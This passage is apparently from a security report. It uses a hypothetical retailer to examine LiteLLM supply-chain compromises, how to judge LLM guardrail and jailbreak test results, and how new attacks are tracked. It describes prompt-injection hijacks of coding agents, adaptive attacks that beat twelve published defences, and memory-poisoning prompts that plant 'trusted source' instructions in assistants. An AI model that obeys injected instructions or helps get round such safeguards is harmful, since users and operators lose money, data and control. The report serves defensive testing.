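Waiting periods work alongside version pinning, which means telling the installer to use one exact version. If Marlow had pinned LiteLLM to 1.82.6 in March, a rebuild would have installed 1.82.6 again. But pinning LiteLLM alone doesn't cover the dozens of packages it needs, and some of the March victims had LiteLLM only because another package had installed it.

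A lock file solves this by recording the exact version of every package and its hash, a short code calculated from the package file's contents. If someone replaces a file, its hash changes and the installer rejects it. According to PyPI, the common command *pip freeze* records only names and versions, so its output isn't a proper lock file.

A pinned package gets no security fixes until somebody changes the pin, and a busy team may leave it for a year. So Marlow needs a regular date for updating its lock file, as well as the exceptions for urgent flaws.

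A hash also shows only that a file hasn't changed since someone recorded the hash. If an engineer had updated Marlow's lock file at noon UTC on 21 October without a waiting period, the lock file would have contained the hash of the malicious version, and every later installation would have matched it.

Digital signatures have a similar limit. A signature shows that the holder of a particular key approved a file and that nobody has altered it since. Proof of origin might have exposed the attack in March, because the attackers uploaded their versions from outside LiteLLM's release process. It was useless in October because the signature was genuine. LiteLLM admits that its own process "built, signed and published" the malware.

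LiteLLM replaced its signing key on 23 October and switched in November to signatures that don't depend on a stored key. This removes one thing that an attacker could steal, but an attacker who controlled the release process could still use it to sign whatever it built.

Comparing the package with the official source code might have revealed the October malware, because the attacker had built the package from a different copy of the code. LiteLLM checked 20 earlier PyPI releases this way after the March attack. Few users would do this for every update, but a registry or security company could do it for everyone.

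### Replacing keys

If Marlow installed a malicious version, deleting it wouldn't be enough, because the attacker would already have copies of the keys. LiteLLM advised anyone who had installed version 1.107.0 on a machine with internet access to assume the attacker had stolen every credential the machine could reach. At Marlow, that would include the keys to both commercial model providers. An engineer would issue new keys from a clean machine, revoke the old ones, and check the providers' logs for use that Marlow couldn't explain.

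Speed matters because the October attacker was using stolen credentials within hours, too soon for a policy of replacing keys every 90 days to have helped those victims. That policy would have helped LiteLLM, though, because the key it exposed on 27 May would have stopped working by 25 August at the latest, more than six weeks before the attacker used it.

PyPI recommends going further, with credentials that expire almost immediately. Under its Trusted Publishers system, a project's build service receives a short-lived token for each release, so there is no permanent PyPI key to steal. LiteLLM adopted the system after the March attack. In October, the attacker got around it by controlling the build service, but it still blocks the method used in March.

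Marlow can apply the same principle to its gateway by using separate keys for testing and live use, each with a monthly spending limit. This would reduce what a thief could do before anyone noticed. A list of which machine holds which key would also help engineers find and revoke keys that might otherwise be forgotten.

### Who finds the malware if everyone waits?

Willison (2026) considers waiting periods probably the best current defence. A company that waits hopes someone else will spot the attack first. The main objection is that if every company waited three days, nobody would install a new version during that time, and the malware might go unnoticed until they all installed it together.

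The March attack partly supports the objection. FutureSearch found the malware because it crashed a machine, and Trend Micro concludes that "we got lucky". More careful attackers would have avoided the crash, and a one-day wait might then have only delayed the infection.

But installing a package in a working business is a poor way to examine it. PyPI works with security researchers who regularly scan packages, and security companies can open a new version on an isolated machine within minutes of its release, so neither needs Marlow to install it first. In the same campaign as the March attack, attackers compromised telnyx, a package for a communications service. PyPI quarantined it automatically after trusted reporters raised the alarm, but that was still 3 hours and 42 minutes after upload.

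The benefit of waiting therefore depends mostly on how good the professional scanners are, and only partly on other users being harmed first. Attackers will try to evade the scanners. They could write malware that does nothing for a week, or that runs only on a chosen company's machines. Waiting longer does little against either, and attackers can lengthen the delay too. Examining what the new code could do is more promising, because dormant malware is still present in the file.

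Attackers might also avoid the waiting period by adding a malicious file to an old, trusted release. PyPI now rejects new files for any release more than 14 days old, which mostly prevents this. Lock files with hashes also protect against it.

### What would settle the timing

To choose a waiting period, Marlow would need to know how the two dangers change with time. For a wait of *d* days, its expected yearly loss from new releases is roughly

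*L*(*d*) = *M* × *u*(*d*) × *C* + *F* × *a*(*d*) × *C*

where *M* is the number of malicious releases a year that Marlow would otherwise install, *u*(*d*) is the share of them that nobody has detected after *d* days, *F* is the number of important fixes, *a*(*d*) is the chance that an attacker exploits the flaw at Marlow during the wait, and *C* is the cost of a break-in. A longer wait reduces the first part and increases the second.

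In the two LiteLLM attacks and the telnyx attack, PyPI blocked the malware in less than four hours. If these cases are typical, *u*(*d*) falls almost to zero within the first day, and waiting a week instead of a day adds a lot of exposure for very little extra protection. But they may not be typical, because the sample includes only malware that somebody found. A malicious release that stole a few companies' keys and then removed itself might never be found.

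PyPI could publish how long each malicious version of an established package took to go from upload to quarantine, and how it was discovered. Discovery by a scanner would be much more reassuring than discovery through a crash, because a scanner can examine the next release too. With PyPI's permission, researchers could also plant harmless test packages that imitate dormant malware and measure how many the scanners catch.

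Decoys could also show how soon attackers exploit a flaw after it is fixed. Researchers could put several hundred gateways on the internet, running the version just before each security fix, and record when the first real attack arrives. They would have to measure the delay from the release and from the advisory separately, which would test LiteLLM's assumption. If attacks usually started within six hours of a release, even a one-day wait would be too long for an exposed gateway, and Marlow would have to take it off the internet or arrange early access to fixes. If they usually started after a week, a three-day wait would add almost no risk.

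## Whether a guardrail test predicts what an attacker will achieve

After updating LiteLLM, an engineer at Marlow can confirm the fix by checking the version number. To check a retrained email filter, the engineer has to attack the assistant and count the successes, and that count is useful only if a real fraudster would have about as much success.

### How a test is built

A guardrail test needs a set of attacks, a target system, a number of attempts, a judge that decides which attempts succeeded, and a control set of harmless requests. Suppose Marlow's tester writes 50 emails designed to get an unwarranted refund and sends each one ten times to a trial copy of the assistant. A script counts the refunds the copy issues. If the attacks produce 15 refunds, the attack success rate is 15 ÷ 500, or 3 per cent. The tester also sends 2,000 honest emails and counts how many the filter blocks.

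To interpret that figure, the tester needs to know how often the assistant fails without an attack. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) measures each system twice, once with plain harmful requests and once under attack. For Marlow, a plain request would be an email from a customer who simply asks for a refund they aren't owed. If 2 per cent of those emails succeed, the injected instructions account for only a third of the failures, and a better injection filter will do little to prevent the rest.

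The choice of target matters because an email that gets past the filter still has to work on the model. *DARWIN* (2026), which tests automated jailbreaks, counts an attack on a guardrail as successful when the guardrail classifies a disguised harmful request as safe. This is a fair way to compare filters, but it would overstate the danger to Marlow. Counting blocked messages can understate the danger, since a filter may mostly block attacks that would have failed anyway. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) instead measured the harm that got through. Fluently worded attacks succeeded about 74 per cent of the time with no safeguard and 3 per cent with a guard model, but five of the six other safeguards made no clear difference.

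The same model can also look safe in one setting and unsafe in another. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 model. Prompt injection failed in all 200 attempts when the model worked in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6 per cent, or 57.1 per cent with extra safeguards.

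### One attempt or a hundred

If each attempt at an attack has a 1 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. A developer may therefore report 1 per cent and a critic 63 per cent for the same guardrail.

Real attempts are often not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the security firm Gray Swan's results for a model released in late 2025. Attacks succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7 per cent chance of success, the rate for 100 attempts would have been above 99 per cent. Some of the attacker's goals were probably easy to achieve and others almost impossible, so the average success rate doesn't describe either group.

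The 15 refunds behind Marlow's 3 per cent might have come from 15 different emails that each worked once, or from one email that worked ten times out of ten and another that worked five times. The second pattern is far worse, because a fraudster would drop the 48 emails that failed and keep sending the best one. Marlow should therefore report the success rate of its worst email as well as the average.

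### How judges get it wrong

It is harder to tell whether a jailbreak worked than whether an attacker got a refund. A refund is either paid or not, but judging a jailbreak means deciding whether the reply is harmful, and most researchers leave that decision to software.

The crudest judges look for refusal phrases and count any reply without one as a successful attack. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested attacks written in languages that are rare in training data. Keyword matching gave a success rate of 96 per cent, while a language model with detailed scoring instructions gave 2.7 per cent. Presumably many replies contained neither a refusal nor anything useful to an attacker. Changing the number and arrangement of attempts also reversed the ranking of two of the attacks they compared.

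Language models make mistakes as judges too. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared automated judges with human labels on 596 replies. It measured precision, the share of flagged replies that are harmful, and recall, the share of harmful replies that the judge flags. A classifier trained for the job had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974. Three general chat models had precision between 0.81 and 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65.

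To see the effect, suppose that 10 per cent of the replies in a test are truly harmful. The reported rate is

reported rate = true rate × recall ÷ precision

The trained classifier would give a figure of 11.7 per cent. A chat model with a precision of 0.9 would give 7.2 per cent if its recall were 0.65, and 0.7 per cent if its recall were 0.06. A developer could therefore make a guardrail look more than ten times as strong by changing the judge.

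If people label a sample of the replies, the tester can estimate precision and recall, then rearrange the formula to estimate the true rate. The sample should come from the tester's own results, because when harmful replies are rare, a larger share of the flags will be mistakes and precision will be lower.

Some judges also refuse to score certain replies. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, the main judge refused to score 240 of 8,003 replies, none of which was itself a refusal. Counting them as failed attacks would have lowered the measured attack success rate against each defence by 7 to 9 percentage points.

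Repeated attempts make a false flag more likely. If a judge wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless replies, a model that never fails still has a 63 per cent chance of at least one flag in 100 attempts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that an attack based on many attempts ranked first in one comparison but last after correcting for the judge's precision. The paper proposes collecting several flagged replies for each forbidden request before concluding that the model has failed.

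### The harmless control set

An attack success rate should be reported with a false positive rate, and even a low false positive rate can mean that most alarms are false. Suppose one of Marlow's commercial providers gets a million requests a day, 100 of which are attacks, and its filter catches 95 per cent of attacks and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of harmless requests. The filter would raise 95 correct alarms and about 5,000 false ones, so only about 2 per cent of the alarms would be real. For half of them to be real, the false positive rate would have to be about one in 10,000.

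A small control set can't verify a false positive rate as low as one in 10,000. If the filter blocks none of 500 harmless requests, its actual rate could still be as high as 0.6 per cent. The provider would need about 30,000 harmless requests without a false alarm to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is that low.

Attackers can also cause false positives deliberately, perhaps to disrupt a service. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) made small changes to harmless images so that a guardrail would classify them as unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard 3 Vision filter blocked none of the original images. It blocked 64 per cent of the altered ones when they came with realistic user requests that the attack hadn't been tuned on. Testing with a control set of ordinary images would not have revealed this weakness.

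### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Most published guardrail tests use a fixed set of attacks, often ones that worked on older models. An adaptive attacker instead tries an attack, looks at how the system responds, and modifies the most promising attempts. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks of this kind on 12 published defences. The researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations.

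They used three kinds of automated attack. One trained a language model by reinforcement learning to write better attacks. Another used a language model to mutate the best earlier attempts. The third, used on only one defence, adjusted the text mathematically. They also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

| Defence | How it works | Best automated success rate |
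|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a defensive prompt tuned against known attacks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate filters | Above 90% |
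| PIGuard | Separate filter | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a hidden test task | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its tool calls | 95% |

Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported 2 per cent on the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks, and Data Sentinel's had reported that it missed almost no attacks. Nasr and colleagues themselves measured rates as low as 1 per cent when they ran AgentDojo's fixed attacks against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. A low score on the fixed attacks therefore gave a buyer almost no indication of how these defences would fare against a determined attacker.

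The human competitors beat all 40 of their challenges. On a subset used to compare them directly with the automated search, the search succeeded 69 per cent of the time and the competitors collectively succeeded 100 per cent of the time.

The attackers had advantages that a fraudster writing to Marlow would lack. The automated search had access to the filters' confidence scores, and the reinforcement learning attacker had details of how each defence worked and 32 sessions of five tries for each target. The attackers didn't always need details of the defence, though, since the search reached 76 per cent against MELON without them.

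Nasr and colleagues gave the attackers plenty of computing power to find out whether each defence could be broken, not what breaking it would cost. Their results therefore don't refute the argument that a guardrail can deter fraud by making it unprofitable. The researchers also accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers. The 12 defences they tested didn't include Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers or CaMeL, so the results don't apply directly to either.

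### Adaptive in name only

Developers now often include their own adaptive test, but some of these tests are very mild. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a defence that compares each request with a store of known jailbreaks. To test it, the developers had a language model replace words in 1,440 jailbreaks with synonyms until the prompts no longer resembled the stored ones. Of the reworded jailbreaks, 1.4 per cent succeeded, compared with 4.9 per cent of the originals.

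An adaptive attacker should never do worse than a fixed set of prompts, because the attacker can always send the original text. The rewording did worse here because it reduced the similarity score without checking whether the jailbreak still worked, which a real attacker would check first.

### What new attacks did to one agent

In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested an agent built on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to hijacking. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the strongest existing attack in AgentDojo succeeded 11 per cent of the time. The team worked with testers from the UK's AI Security Institute to write new attacks aimed at this model, and the best of them succeeded 81 per cent of the time.

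The team developed the new attacks on some of the simulated office tasks and measured them on others it had set aside, so the results don't just reflect wordings that happened to suit a few tasks. The attacks also worked in AgentDojo's banking, travel and messaging environments, so an attacker might not need to know much about the company using the agent.

CAISI then looked at five malicious goals separately, from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57 per cent with one attempt and 80 per cent with 25, but the rates for individual goals varied widely. Stealing a large amount of data seldom worked, but running a malicious program often did, and that could give an attacker control of the user's computer.

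Claude 3.5 Sonnet is long out of date, so these rates don't describe today's agents. But the jump from 11 to 81 per cent is still a good reason to distrust a test result based only on old attacks.

### Results for recent models

Leading models have become much harder to hijack in published tests. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. In a more general test by Gray Swan, 2.0 per cent of attacks succeeded within 15 attempts, down from 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it includes. Anthropic also temporarily gave that model's cybersecurity filters a wider safety margin while it worked to reduce false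 positives.

GPT-6 Sol's resistance to injection depends on the type of attack. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures from 7 October, in which the model resisted 99.99 per cent of direct injections but 97.13 per cent of indirect ones. Marlow mainly faces indirect injections, because the instructions arrive in customers' emails. At a failure rate of 2.87 per cent, a fraudster would have about a 95 per cent chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts.

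Outside testers still find attacks that work. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* simulates long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Its software checks whether the harmful action took place, which avoids the errors of language model judges. PromptArmor is a security company with an interest in finding weaknesses, but that interest does not invalidate the attacks its software verified.

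### Zero in 720, then a break

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a recent case in which a test result can be compared with what an attacker achieved. In its auto mode, a classifier checks each action so that the user doesn't have to approve it. Anthropic commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test this mode before making it the default in August. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in a similar mode of OpenAI's Codex, 5.83 per cent of attempts succeeded.

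Trajectory Labs kept its scenarios hidden from Anthropic, which is good practice. But it tuned the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the newer models faced a fixed set of unfamiliar attacks. The test also couldn't measure how much the classifier added, because the average success rate against the Claude models was already 0.09 per cent with auto mode off and no other safeguards.

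Willison asked for more independent confirmation the day after the announcement. Before the end of August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger had published an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode. When asked to summarise a web page, the agent ended up running his code. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that he tried three variants five times each, with success rates of 60 to 80 per cent. Fifteen runs are few, but they are enough to show that the true rate for these attacks was above 0.4 per cent. At that rate, the chance of three or more successes in five runs would have been less than one in a million.

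Rehberger's attack relied on a series of steps that each looked harmless. According to his paraphrase of Anthropic's reply, auto mode relies on "a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee". Willison (2026) later accepted a reader's point that the attack wasn't a classic prompt injection, because the model never obeyed malicious instructions from the page. The commissioned test may therefore have been accurate for the kind of attack it covered.

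Even with that distinction, the test doesn't predict what an attacker will achieve, because an attacker can use whichever kind of attack works. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* also describes an attack that did use prompt injections, which the researchers spread through a software library's source code. It let them run code through auto mode with several Claude models and through Codex's equivalent mode with GPT-5.5. One of the Claude models was Sonnet 5, which had resisted all 720 attempts.

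The classifier may still be better than asking people to approve each command. In another Anthropic study, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among routine requests for approval. They rejected it 13.6 per cent of the time, while auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. This is useful evidence about accidents and crude attacks, but nobody had designed the commands to get past the classifier.

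### How many attempts are enough

If every attempt in a test fails, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the true success rate is no higher than about 3 divided by the number of attempts. The true rate could therefore still be as high as about 1 per cent after 300 failed attempts, or about 0.4 per cent after 720.

The rule assumes that attempts are independent, but Trajectory Labs ran each of its 72 scenarios ten times. If a scenario nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds, the nine repeats add little information. In the extreme case, the test amounts to 72 attempts, and the upper limit is about 4 per cent. Marlow would usually learn more from 300 different emails than from 30 emails sent ten times each. Neither limit applies to kinds of attack that the test left out.

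Comparing two versions takes more attempts than most people expect. Suppose Marlow wants to know whether a new filter has let the attack success rate rise from 2 to 4 per cent. With the usual standards (an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real rise and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm in a two-sided test), the number of attempts for each version is

*n* = (1.96 × √(2 × 0.03 × 0.97) + 0.84 × √(0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96))² ÷ 0.02² ≈ 1,140

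The 0.03 is the average of the two rates. With only 100 attempts per version, Marlow would have less than a 15 per cent chance of detecting that fraudsters had become twice as likely to succeed.

### A regression routine for Marlow

Marlow should retest after any change to the weights, system prompt, filter, threshold, tools or agent framework, to catch regressions, which are faults that a change introduces or brings back. It should also test after a real fraud or a newly published technique that applies to its assistant. Its commercial providers may change their models without notice, so Marlow needs to run a small test every week even when it has changed nothing itself.

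Every attack that has worked on the assistant should stay in the regression set, along with a few variants, because a fix can let through attacks that were previously blocked. Anthropic saw this happen when it strengthened auto mode with Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Apollo shared some successful attacks, Anthropic improved the classifier, and Apollo tested it again with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those that the old one had caught. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

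Marlow can use hidden attacks too. Its tester would write new attack emails and keep them from the engineers who tune the filter. Once the engineers have seen an email to repair a flaw, it moves to the regression set and the tester writes a replacement. An attack should leave the regression set only when Marlow removes the tool it depended on.

The sizes and limits below are illustrative, and a company with more to lose would choose stricter ones.

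| Part of the test | Size | Result that blocks release |
|---|---|---|
| Old attacks | 60 emails, 20 attempts each | A repaired attack works again, and works at least twice more in 200 further attempts |
| Hidden attacks | 300 emails, 4 attempts each | A statistically clear rise over the current version |
| Adaptive session | Two days for a tester who knows how the filter works | A method that gets a refund at least once in 20 attempts |
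| Honest emails | 5,000, with extra ones about refunds | A statistically clear rise in blocked emails |
| All of the above | Every attempt | Any exposure of another customer's records |

If an old attack has started working again and succeeds one time in ten, twenty attempts have an 88 per cent chance of revealing it. The chance falls to 18 per cent if the attack succeeds only one time in a hundred. The 5,000 honest emails are enough to detect a rise in the false positive rate from 0.5 to 1 per cent. Marlow should test the current version and the new one on the same day, because a difference from last month's results might be due to a change in a provider's model.

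A blocked release can still be better than the version already in use. If fraudsters are exploiting a flaw in the current filter, Marlow might reasonably release a fix even if it lets two minor old attacks work again.

### Where test tools fit in

Garak, an open-source scanner that NVIDIA maintains, sends a model a large collection of known attacks and uses automated detectors to score the replies. It suits the weekly run and broad checks of a new model. PyRIT, from Microsoft, is a set of components for building attacks. One component might have a language model write each new message in response to the target's last reply, while another scores the result. PyRIT takes more work to set up but is better for adaptive sessions.

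Neither tool has a built-in check for a wrongful refund at Marlow. An engineer has to write the check that determines whether an attack succeeded, and connect the tool to a trial copy of the whole assistant, with a mailbox and a simulated payment system. If Marlow tests only the model, it will measure the wrong system. CAISI has published its improved version of AgentDojo, which is a useful starting point for testing agents that use tools.

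The automated scores need checking by hand. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, one automated attacker raised its score by repeating a phrase many times, which showed nothing useful about the defence. Marlow should also record the exact version of each tool and judge. Otherwise, the filter will seem weaker when an update adds harder attacks, or stronger when the judge becomes more lenient.

### What fixed sets are still good for

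Supporters of fixed sets can reply that critics expect the wrong thing from them. A set of old attacks can show whether today's version of a guardrail is worse than yesterday's, even though it can't predict what an inventive attacker would do. It does this better than an adaptive test because the attacks stay the same. In a two-day test by a human, a new filter may score worse simply because the tester had a good idea on the second day.

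Fixed attack sets are useful as regression tests. Apollo's work with Anthropic shows that improving a guardrail can make it worse at stopping some old attacks, so someone has to check for this. Many real attackers also copy what they find online, so blocking known attacks prevents some fraud. But most of the 12 defences' developers made the mistake of presenting a low attack success rate on a fixed set as evidence of safety.

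### Data that would show which tests predict attacks

Researchers could settle the question by comparing test results with how the same guardrails later performed in use. Before each release, developers would record how often the guardrail was beaten by a fixed set of attacks, an automated attacker with a stated budget and a group of paid testers. They would also record how many hours and how much money each success took. After six months, outside researchers would count the real attacks that had worked against each guardrail and see which test's ranking best matched that count. They would need perhaps 20 or 30 guardrails from several developers, and they would have to adjust for how many attackers each one had faced.

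Counting the real successes would be the hardest part. If 100 requests in a million are attacks and 5 per cent of those succeed, a random sample of 10,000 requests would probably contain no successes. The auditors would have to concentrate on risky cases, such as conversations that a classifier flagged or that led to a payment, and take a smaller random sample of the rest. They would also have to publish the results for guardrails that failed, which developers may be reluctant to allow.

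## Whether new attacks are noticed and answered in time

Marlow can only retest attacks its staff know about, so it needs a routine for learning about new techniques, deciding which ones matter to its assistant, and acting on those before an attacker uses them.

### Where warnings come from

No source is both the quickest and the most reliable, so Marlow needs several.

| Source | When the warning tends to arrive | What it can establish | Main weakness |
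|---|---|---|---|
| Package alerts | Within hours | A particular version is malicious or flawed | May come after the damage |
| KEV | Once someone has confirmed an attack | Attackers have used the flaw | Lists only flaws with a CVE |
| Bug bounties and reports sent to Marlow | Whenever a finder writes in | The attack works on this assistant | Duplicates and false alarms |
| Developers' threat reports | Weeks or months after the first attempts | People are trying the technique on real users | The developer chooses what to publish |
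| Preprints (papers posted before peer review) | Often before attackers use the technique | It works in a laboratory | Attackers may never bother with it |
| ATLAS | From days to more than a year | How the attack works, step by step | Speed varies a great deal |

Even the fastest source can be too slow, as it was for October's malicious LiteLLM release.

ATLAS can report incidents quickly when its own staff investigate them. Sundar announced the OpenClaw findings on 9 February 2026, six days after the last of the four incidents. But ATLAS is more useful for planning than for warning of new attacks. The consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) recommends exploring it for threat modelling, which means working out in advance how someone might attack a system, because teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook risks or treat them as a formality.

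Secondhand summaries of new attacks appear quickly but need checking. On 10 February 2026, Microsoft reported finding 50 prompts from 31 companies that were meant to alter the memory of AI assistants. Two days later, the incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had an entry on the report. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026) gives the number of companies as over 50, apparently confusing companies with prompts. This mistake matters little, but a similar one about which software versions are affected could lead an engineer to fix the wrong server.

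### A weekly routine

Marlow's routine could work like this.

1. **Collect.** Software checks package alerts and KEV every hour against Marlow's lock file and inventory. It messages the engineer on call only if something matches.
2. **Read.** Once a week, the tester spends two hours on the slower sources and writes one line about each new technique. A new wording for a known technique goes under the existing entry.
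3. **Ask three questions.** Does the assistant have the component that the attack needs? Has anyone used the technique outside research? What could it reach at Marlow?
4. **Decide.** The tester, an engineer and the security lead choose an outcome for each technique at a half-hour meeting, and record who owns it and when it is due.
5. **Follow up.** The next meeting starts with overdue items. Any change to the assistant's components reopens the decisions that depended on them.

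The tester can answer the first question from the inventory and the third from the list of permissions. For the second, the tester can start with the ATLAS maturity label and then look for newer reports. A technique that has worked only in a laboratory may still be worth testing if it could expose every customer's records.

| Outcome | When Marlow chooses it | Owner | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
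| Library ticket | A package it runs has a relevant flaw | Platform engineer | Today, this week or the next monthly update, depending on the flaw's rank |
| New guardrail test | The assistant has the component and the attack could reach money or customer data | Tester | Ten working days, or two if attackers already use it |
| Removed permission | The attack works and Marlow can't tolerate the loss while it repairs the filter | Head of customer service | Same day, with a review after a month |
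| Recorded decision to do nothing | The component is absent or the possible harm is trivial | Security lead | At the meeting, with a review after six months |

The head of customer service is responsible for decisions to remove permissions, because their staff lose the feature. If that person is away, the engineer on call needs the authority to switch the feature off. If the team does nothing because the system lacks the component an attack targets, the record should name that component, since "not relevant" will mean little to someone reading it a year later.

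### Planting false memories

Some assistants keep notes from one conversation to use in later ones. A memory poisoning attack puts false facts or instructions into those notes. This attack is a useful test of the routine because its history is fairly well documented.

OpenAI gave ChatGPT a lasting memory in February 2024, and the researcher Johann Rehberger found ways to attack it that May, according to Learn Prompting's *Hacking ChatGPT's Memory System using Prompt Injection*. Rehberger's own account, Embrace the Red's *ChatGPT*, describes attacks using a shared document, an image and a web page. When the user referred to a Google document containing hidden instructions, ChatGPT followed them and used its memory tool to save the attacker's statements as facts about the user, which then appeared in new conversations. The web page attack was harder, apparently because OpenAI had added some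 protection to browsing, but Rehberger sometimes got past it.

OpenAI closed the report as a "Model Safety Issue" and didn't treat it as a security vulnerability. PromptRiskDB's *Hacking ChatGPT's Memories with Prompt Injection*, an unofficial copy of the later ATLAS case study, lists no CVE. A company that followed only CVEs and KEV would therefore have received no warning.

OODA Loop's *New hack uses prompt injection to corrupt Gemini's long-term memory* describes how Rehberger later planted lasting memories in Google's Gemini by getting around defences that limit the use of tools while the model processes untrusted text. The security company Tenable found another way to plant memories in ChatGPT. By then, ChatGPT used a separate model without access to memories for browsing, but a malicious page could make that model pass instructions to the main model in its answer. According to Tenable's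 *OpenAI ChatGPT "Command Memories" Injection via SearchGPT*, the company first tried to contact OpenAI in December 2024, and no fix had been deployed at the time of publication.

Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) appears to be the first report of this attack being used outside research. Over 60 days, Microsoft looked at links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts meant to plant favourable memories. Many were behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on company websites. Clicking a button opened the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in, asking for a summary and telling the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. All the prompts came from real businesses promoting themselves, including one security vendor. Free tools for adding such buttons were already available.

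| Date | Event | Time since the first demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Rehberger demonstrates the attack on ChatGPT | – |
| By 10 February 2026 | ATLAS has an entry, which Microsoft cites by number | At most 21 months |
| 10 February 2026 | Microsoft reports use by 31 companies | 21 months |

If Microsoft's 60-day period ended just before publication, the earliest of these attempts dates from about mid-December 2025, 19 months after the demonstration. The real delay may be shorter, because nobody seems to have published a search of earlier traffic for such attempts. The 21 months measures how long it took for advertisers' use to become public, and criminals may have started earlier or may still prefer other methods.

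Microsoft's report doesn't show how many of the attempts worked. Success varied between assistants and over time, and Microsoft could no longer reproduce several behaviours that people had reported in its own Copilot.

### What Marlow could have done with the warning

Suppose Marlow's assistant was already running in May 2024 without long-term memory. The security lead would have needed to answer only the first question, and would then have recorded a decision to do nothing unless someone added memory.

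In spring 2026, an update to the agent framework adds an option to remember customers' preferences, such as a usual delivery address. This reopens the old decision, and the answers are now different. Marlow would have the component, and companies are using the technique. One email could also affect how the assistant treats later emails from other customers, long after a clerk has dealt with the first. Marlow caps refunds at £1,000 a day, so it could lose £30,000 in a month if nobody noticed a planted instruction to approve refunds.

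Marlow could turn the memory on but remove the assistant's permission to write to it while processing an email. A clerk would add each preference, and the agent framework would keep every customer's notes separate. This resembles Embrace the Red's advice that assistants shouldn't call tools automatically once untrusted text has entered a conversation. The tester would also write a new kind of guardrail test, because one that ended with the first reply would miss the attack. The new test would send a malicious email in one session, start a second session for a different customer, and check whether the assistant's behaviour had changed.

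A planted memory is harder to investigate than an ordinary injection. Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) explains that an attacker can stage the attack over time, so the harmful behaviour appears outside the context that caused it. Marlow should therefore save the source and date of each note. An engineer who later finds a false note can then delete everything from the same source.

Clerks may also use outside assistants that have memories. Microsoft provides searches that look through emails, chat messages and click records for suspicious links to AI assistants, meaning links that carry prompts with words such as "remember" or "trusted source". The searches reach back 30 days at most, but a planted memory can last much longer, so clerks should also check the saved memories in their own settings.

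A team that had prepared for exactly what Rehberger showed in 2024 might still have missed the later attack, because a filter that screens documents and web pages for instructions wouldn't necessarily check a prompt that arrives through a link and looks as if the user typed it. The early warning identified memory as the target but not how attackers would deliver the instructions. This is a good reason to restrict memory writes, whatever the source of the request.

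### Weekly checks and attacks that last hours

The Cloud Security Alliance's controls call for detection updates every week and vulnerability checks every month. The Alliance's guidance sets a minimum of one independent assessment a year and recommends more after significant changes or incidents.

The yearly assessment would have been frequent enough for memory poisoning, but even the weekly check is far too infrequent for a malicious package. The LiteLLM malware in March was on PyPI for 2.53 hours. If Marlow had checked its packages once a week at a random time, it would have had a 1.5 per cent chance of checking while the malware was available (2.53 of 168 hours). With a monthly check, the chance would have been about 0.3 per cent.

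An hourly check would help Marlow replace stolen keys sooner, but it couldn't reliably prevent the theft, because nobody knew about the malware when the first users installed it. Only a rule already in force, such as a waiting period for new versions, could have reliably prevented the theft. Marlow should therefore use the weekly meeting to check that such rules are still on, and leave urgent alerts to software and the engineer on call.

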